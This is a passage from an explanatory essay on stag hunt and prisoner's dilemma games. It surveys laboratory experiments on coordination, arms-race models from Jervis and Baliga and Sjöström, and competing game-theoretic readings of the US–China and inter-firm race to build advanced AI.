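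These results depend on how the stag hunt is defined. The eight games where T is 25 or 45 are not stag hunts under Peña and colleagues' strict definition, because T is below P. Two of them also fail the Stanford Encyclopedia's looser definition, because T is below S. In the last period, 72% of choices in these eight games were stag, compared with 30% in the eight where T is above P. Under the strict definition, only one of the eight stag hunts had a majority for stag. Stag was probably less common in these games because a higher T also raises the required confidence, but the experiment can't separate the two.

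Some of the participants' caution came from the experiment's design. Dal Bó and colleagues had two other groups of students each play just one of the sixteen games repeatedly, with changing partners. One game required 40% confidence that the partner would hunt stag, and the other 62%. In both, students hunted stag much more often than those who played the same game among fifteen others. In the second, stag became common even though hare was risk dominant. Giving players five moves instead of two did not bring the rates back down, so mere complexity doesn't explain the gap. The neighbouring games on the screen seem to explain part of it, since in the first period students hunted stag more often in a game whose neighbours had large basins. Dislike of risk explained little of the caution. When the researchers paid students in chances of winning $35 instead of dollars, which should make caution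 about money irrelevant, the students played almost exactly the same way.

Two stag hunts can also require the same confidence that the other player will hunt stag and still produce different behaviour. Silva describes a pair that each required about 54%. In the first round, 64% of people hunted stag in one game and 81% in the other, and by round 75 the figures were 50% and 88%. The second game offered a larger advantage for hunting stag together over hunting hare together. This difference, R minus P, also affected cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Payoff dominance fails as an all-or-nothing rule, but people in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma seem to respond to how much they would gain if everyone cooperated.

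### Groups and teams

Larger groups find it harder to reach the best outcome in a stag hunt. In 1990, the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people each choose an effort from 1 to 7. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each point of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each point of their own effort. Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7, and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A person who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

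For two people choosing only between 1 and 7, this is a stag hunt with a required confidence of exactly 50%. In a group of 15, a person needs to be 50% sure that all 14 others will choose 7. If the others decide independently, the person needs to be about 95% sure of each. Nearly a third of people chose 7 in the first round, but by the tenth, 72% chose 1. Dal Bó and colleagues credit these experiments, along with the first ones on the stag hunt, with persuading economists that risk dominance determines the outcome of such games.

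Pairs can do much better when they have a little time together. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025) had 606 Purdue University students play a stag hunt framed as a job. Each student in a pair chose between an individual task, which always paid 73, and a team task, which paid 87 if both chose it and 17 to a student who chose it alone. The team task was therefore the better choice only for a student who was more than 80% confident that the other would choose it too.

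Each pair played three rounds. Before each round, either student could spend 15 points to raise the payoff of successful teamwork for the rest of the match. The size of the increase varied between matches, from 2 to 20 points. If it was 20 and both students spent the points before the first round, the team task became worth 127, and the required confidence fell from 80% to 51%.

The students chose the team task 86% of the time, far more often than in most experiments with such a high required confidence. Unlike strangers who meet once, the partners could react to each other over three rounds. The instructions also referred to teams, and a payment worked as a signal. Students were 10 percentage points more likely to choose the team task if their partner had just invested. Kuhle's hunters look at each other's gear for the same kind of signal.

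Even so, in a quarter of the matches at least one partner chose the individual task at least once. Gill and colleagues found that differences between the students explained part of this variation. At the start, every student played seven ordinary stag hunts without seeing any results. Those who tended to choose stag in these games, especially when its basin was large, were more likely to invest and to choose the team task later.

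### Whether the name of the game predicts the play

Strangers' first choices don't show the textbook contrast between a prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody cooperates, and a stag hunt, in which everyone might. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemmas of Gächter and colleagues, between 47% and 64% of online workers cooperated, although defecting earned more money whatever the other player did. In the first period at Brown, nine of the sixteen stag hunts had less cooperation than the 61% in the first of those prisoner's dilemmas. The comparison is loose because Brown students are not online workers, but people's first choices are not a reliable way to tell which game they are playing.

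The size of the payoffs often affects cooperation more than the type of game does. In Barcelona, cooperation was 17 percentage points lower in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. At Brown, it ranged from 97% to 9% across the sixteen stag hunts as T and S varied.

Classifying a game as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt predicts behaviour better when people have time to learn. Players in the stag hunt at Brown drifted towards all hunting stag or all hunting hare, the game's two stable outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation tends to decline when players have too little to gain from future cooperation. Among the Nottingham students, it fell from game to game even though they never learned what the others had chosen.

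## Arms races: a dispute over which game is being played

Unlike people in an experiment, who can read their payoffs off a screen, governments deciding whether to build weapons have to guess the other side's payoffs from what it says and does. The right policy depends on what they conclude.

### Restraint or victory

The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used Rousseau's hunters as a model of states that have no world government to protect them. Cooperating means staying disarmed, and defecting means arming. In his stag hunt every state ranks the outcomes in the same way, from best to worst:

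1. Neither state arms (R).
2. It arms and the other does not (T).
3. Both arm, with a high risk of war (P).
4. It stays disarmed and the other arms (S).

This is the order of Game B, and reversing the first two outcomes gives the order of Game A. So the classification depends on whether a government prefers mutual restraint to victory. As Jervis puts it, a prisoner's dilemma adds offensive reasons for defecting to the defensive ones.

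This comparison is easy to leave out. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum compares Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building. It recommends building because Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built. It never considers the case in which neither builds. That case is needed to tell the two games apart, because being exploited is harmful in both.

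In a stag hunt, a government needs a reason to trust its rival and some protection in case that trust is misplaced. Suppose better defences raise the payoff of a state that disarms alone in Game B from 0 to 1. The probability it must assign to its rival disarming before it will disarm too then falls from 2/3 to 1/2. In Game A, arming is still the best move with the same defences, so an agreement needs something that removes the gain from arming, such as sanctions or the prospect of losing the rival's cooperation later.

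A government that misjudges its rival does worse either way. If it mistakes a stag hunter for an exploiter, it arms, its rival arms in reply, and with Game B's payoffs each gets 2 instead of 4. If it mistakes an exploiter for a stag hunter, it disarms alone and gets 0 instead of 2.

Jervis thinks states arm mainly because they fear being exploited, so states that can survive being cheated find it easier to cooperate. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with a stable political system, could wait until an aggressor had shown his intentions. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait, and it claimed a right to interfere in the politics of its smaller neighbours. A state that can safely wait is in effect moving second, so it doesn't have to guess what the other side will do.

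Even Jervis mixes up the labels once. In discussing a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country, he calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma with many players. But he assumes that each is willing to stay if most of the others stay, which makes it a stag hunt. The guarantee could therefore persuade people to stay, because they would lose less by leaving late and would not have to rush to leave first.

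### Why arming does not reveal the game

Many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, a problem Jervis calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the King that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were right that the German fleet was aimed at them, but that they often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies were to their own fleet.

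We therefore can't infer a state's payoffs from the fact that it arms. A state with Game B's payoffs arms whenever it thinks its rival is less than 2/3 likely to hold back, and a state with Game A's payoffs arms whatever it expects its rival to do. Two states with stag hunt payoffs that fear each other produce the same arms race as two states bent on conquest. Telling them apart requires knowing what each would do if it were sure the other would stay disarmed, and states are seldom sure of that.

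Diplomacy is not a reliable guide either. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) compares two British attempts to limit German naval power. Around 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday", the Germans took a hard line, and an arms race followed, which historians often trace to mutual distrust rather than to any wish for war. In 1935 the British tried much the same approach, and Germany agreed to keep its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, though Hitler did not intend to keep the agreement. Germany's response to each proposal therefore did not establish whether it was an exploiter or a stag hunter.

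*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that both games are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and recommends better models of how states can enforce agreements without an authority above them. This criticism is reasonable for a single-round game with two moves, since arming takes years and each side can react to the other. But any model with more rounds still has to include what a state gains by exploiting a rival's restraint.

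### How small doubts spread

Suppose a state has Game B's payoffs and thinks there is a probability e that its rival has Game A's. Such a rival will certainly arm, so the chance that the state's rival holds back is at most 1 − e. The state needs that chance to be at least 2/3 to cooperate, so e can be at most 1/3. For a state with Game C's payoffs, the limit is 3/5.

That is the most favourable case, because a rival with Game B's payoffs also has doubts and may arm out of fear. If e is 10%, the state also has to be at least 74% sure that a rival with Game B's payoffs will not arm.

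Baliga and Sjöström show that such fears can reinforce each other until both states arm. In their model, each state knows its own inclination to arm but not its rival's. Suppose the payoffs are those of Game B, except that each state's T is equally likely to be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.1 and only that state knows it. Arming is dominant only for the 5% of states whose T is above 4. For the rest, the required confidence is 2/(6 − T).

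1. The 5% with T above 4 arm whatever they expect.
2. No state can then be more than 95% sure that its rival will hold back. A state with T above about 3.89 needs to be surer than that, so it arms too, and the share that arms rises to 10%.
3. Now no state can be more than 90% sure, and the share rises to 16%.
4. Further rounds take it to 25%, 38%, 66% and then 100%.

Every state arms, although 95% would prefer that neither side did. The states' payoffs are unrelated to each other, whereas the hunters in a global game all estimate the same fact.

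The chain depends on there being states at every level of reluctance. If 5% of states had Game A's payoffs and the other 95% had exactly Game B's, the chain would stop after the first step, because a state with Game B's payoffs will hold back if it is only 67% sure that the other state won't arm. Baliga and Sjöström work out which distributions of payoffs make an arms race certain, and find that some do so no matter how rare the truly aggressive states are.

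Non-binding talk can break the chain. One might not expect this, because of Aumann's objection: every state wants its rival disarmed, so every state has a reason to claim that it is peaceful. But Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which the messages carry information. Their simplified version has three kinds of state:

- A very tough state always arms.
- A normal state arms only if it is almost sure that the other will.
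- A fairly tough state wants to do whatever the other does.

The fairly tough states announce that they are hawks, and the other two kinds announce that they are doves. A state that calls itself a hawk makes its rival more likely to arm, but it also becomes certain what the rival will do, and a fairly tough state values that certainty most. The other two kinds care more about keeping the rival from arming.

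A normal state that hears "dove" knows that the speaker is either normal or very tough. If very tough states are rare, it can hold back, because the nervous states that would have spread fear have already identified themselves. Talk can then cut the probability of an arms race from one to nearly zero, though the two sides may still ignore each other's messages. Baliga and Sjöström add that a large advantage from striking first, which some governments believed existed in 1914, makes the game more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which talk does not help.

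### Two readings of the race to build advanced AI

Analysts disagree about the same ranking for artificial intelligence. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all intellectual work at least as well as the best humans, or superintelligence, which goes far beyond them. The players are usually the United States and China. Cooperating means holding back, and defecting means racing to build such a system first.

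Advocates of racing think that the winner could dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct this view as a prisoner's dilemma before arguing against it:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is the dominant strategy here, so a state that expects its rival to reason the same way should try to win. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

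Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower P from 2 to 1 because a race raises the risk of nuclear war and of losing control of the technology. They also lower T from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, since rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But T now equals R, which puts the game on the border between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, where a state should hold back only if it is certain that its rival will. Their argument works only if T falls a little further. If T fell to 2.5, a state would need to be 67% sure that its rival would hold back.

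Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They accept the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival, but argue that, if so, even the winner would be in great danger. A rival that saw the project coming might attack before it was finished, or the builder might lose control of the system. If the builder kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home. Two states that saw this would both rather hold back, and each would race only if it believed the other was racing. The table compares the readings.

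| Version | T, R, P, S | Gain from racing alone | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1 | No level is enough |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, first revision | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | No level is enough |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, second revision | 3, 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 2, 10, 1, 0 | −8 | 11% |

(Katzke and Futerman's printed matrix fits their description only if the second player's payoff comes first in each cell.)

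The first revision shows that the danger of a mutual race cannot settle which game is being played. That danger lowers P, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as T is above R. The answer depends on how dangerous it would be to race alone, because that danger lowers T.

Katzke and Futerman's best argument is that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to catch up, which is also when its builder would be most likely to lose control of it. Someone who expects the winner of the race to gain such an advantage therefore also has a reason to fear winning.

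The strongest reply is that a state with no rival close behind can take the time to develop adequate controls. Katzke and Futerman themselves acknowledge that a race adds to the danger by pushing states to build before they have those controls. To that extent, the danger comes from the race rather than the technology, so it lowers P more than T, and the game may still be a prisoner's dilemma.

Another weakness of the stag hunt reading is that cooperation may require a great deal of trust. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect, and 11% is a low bar. But one of their own examples sets a much higher one. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back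 only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. This is still a stag hunt, but a treaty would need very good inspection.

They are optimistic about inspection because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites could see, and inspectors could probably tell it apart from civilian work. They accept that this would change if developers could spread training over many small sites or make it much cheaper. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better chips and algorithms will eventually make the huge data centres unnecessary.

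Advocates of racing also say that the rival will race anyway, so holding back only means losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the rival's racing isn't certain, and that a state makes it more likely by racing itself. They take no position on what a state should do if it were certain. Their reply is a good one for a state in a stag hunt, but it wouldn't persuade a state with the payoffs in the first matrix.

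### Models in which the risk decides the game

Other authors build models in which the size of the danger determines the game. In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states each choose whether to race or pause. The result depends on how far one is ahead, how much the winner gains, how uncertain it is that superintelligence is possible, and above all how bad it would be to lose control of it. They find four regions:

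| Region | What is stable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Losing control would be so bad that racing offers no worthwhile gain |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Both prefer a mutual pause, but each fears pausing alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The risk deters the leader, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the rival's victory more than the catastrophe |

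The Trust category is the stag hunt. The Preemption category includes the prisoner's dilemma and is most common when the two states are nearly level. A smaller prize for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

A simpler calculation shows how the harm from losing control changes the game. Suppose two equal states value a safe win at 1 and a safe loss at 0. Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster, the figure Roussel and colleagues use, and a disaster is worth −C to each state, whoever causes it. A state that races alone always wins, and otherwise the two are equally likely to win. Then R is 0.5, T is 0.85 − 0.15C, P is 0.425 − 0.15C and S is −0.15C.

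| Cost of disaster (C) | Gain from racing alone | Game | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 3 | −0.10 | Stag hunt | 81% |
| 5 | −0.40 | Stag hunt | 52% |
| 10 | −1.15 | Stag hunt | 27% |

The game becomes a stag hunt when a disaster is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a win is good. Racing remains the best reply to a rival that races, however bad the disaster, because the state faces the same risk either way. The threshold depends on how careful a lone racer would be. If its risk were 5% instead of 15%, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma until a disaster was more than 9 times as bad as a win is good. So people who agree on how bad a disaster would be can still disagree about which game is being played.

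Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because experts and the public increasingly fear a loss of control. Public concern is only indirect evidence, though, since the outcome in the model depends on how a government weighs the risk.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Racing means always going at top speed, and pacing means keeping level with safety research.

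| Risk of disaster from racing | Stable outcomes | Range if α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Above 1 |

At the lower limit, two firms that start level do equally well whether both race or both pace, because racing makes both firms' profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which exactly offsets the risk. Below that limit, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so the low-risk case is deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. People outside the firms may judge the outcome differently, because the calculation counts only profits.

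Between the limits, both firms prefer pacing, but racing is the best reply to a rival that races, so the game is the dynamic counterpart of a stag hunt. The upper limit concerns a leader whose rival never slows down. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, it gives up (1 − g)α in the growth of its own profits and avoids the risk. Above the upper limit, the leader gains by slowing down at least for a while, so a race in which nobody ever slows down is no longer stable. Faster safety research lowers both limits and so favours pacing.

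These results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, firms use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so a rival may see their progress only after a lag. A firm that breaks the pace gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before the rival notices. The rival can never close this lead, because both firms run at top speed from then on. Between the two limits, pacing is therefore stable only if the lag is short enough.

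With the table's numbers, a discount rate of 3, and a risk that is the same at any distance beyond safety, the longest lag that pacing can survive is about 0.61 units of time when the risk is 0.9, but only 0.09 when it is 0.6. When the risk is above the upper limit, pacing can survive any lag. With any lag, though, mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal work.

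An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again and that each firm suspects its rival may be a kind that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster. If it is weak, two rational firms almost certainly stop. In between, either can happen, and faster information can do harm because a firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second. If both wait, neither stops right away.

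Experimental evidence is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and earned more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback. People were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind and, in an exploratory analysis, after their opponent had chosen it. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would lead to fewer unsafe choices, but they found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Matching an opponent fits a stag hunt, but it also fits tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The setback also affected only the person who took the risk, so the experiment left out the shared catastrophe on which the stag hunt reading depends.

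### What firms and governments say they want

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs DeepMind's competitor Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow development. In September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" to give safety research time to catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

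Taken at face value, these answers fit a stag hunt, since they rank mutual restraint above racing alone. But a firm that planned to race would also want its rivals to slow down, so Aumann's objection applies. Critics add that government rules could protect the leading firms' profits from new competitors, which would give those firms a reason to support pacing even if they did not fear a disaster. Letting an outside evaluator see internal systems would be more convincing than a speech, because a firm that planned to race in secret would have more to lose from it.

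Governments have said less to suggest restraint. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies that winning is the best outcome. They think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and warn that American racing could provoke it to start. Advocates of racing point instead to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

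Even if Rendall and colleagues are right about China, its restraint is weak evidence about its payoffs. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. A government that holds back because it doubts superintelligence is possible might race if it became convinced.
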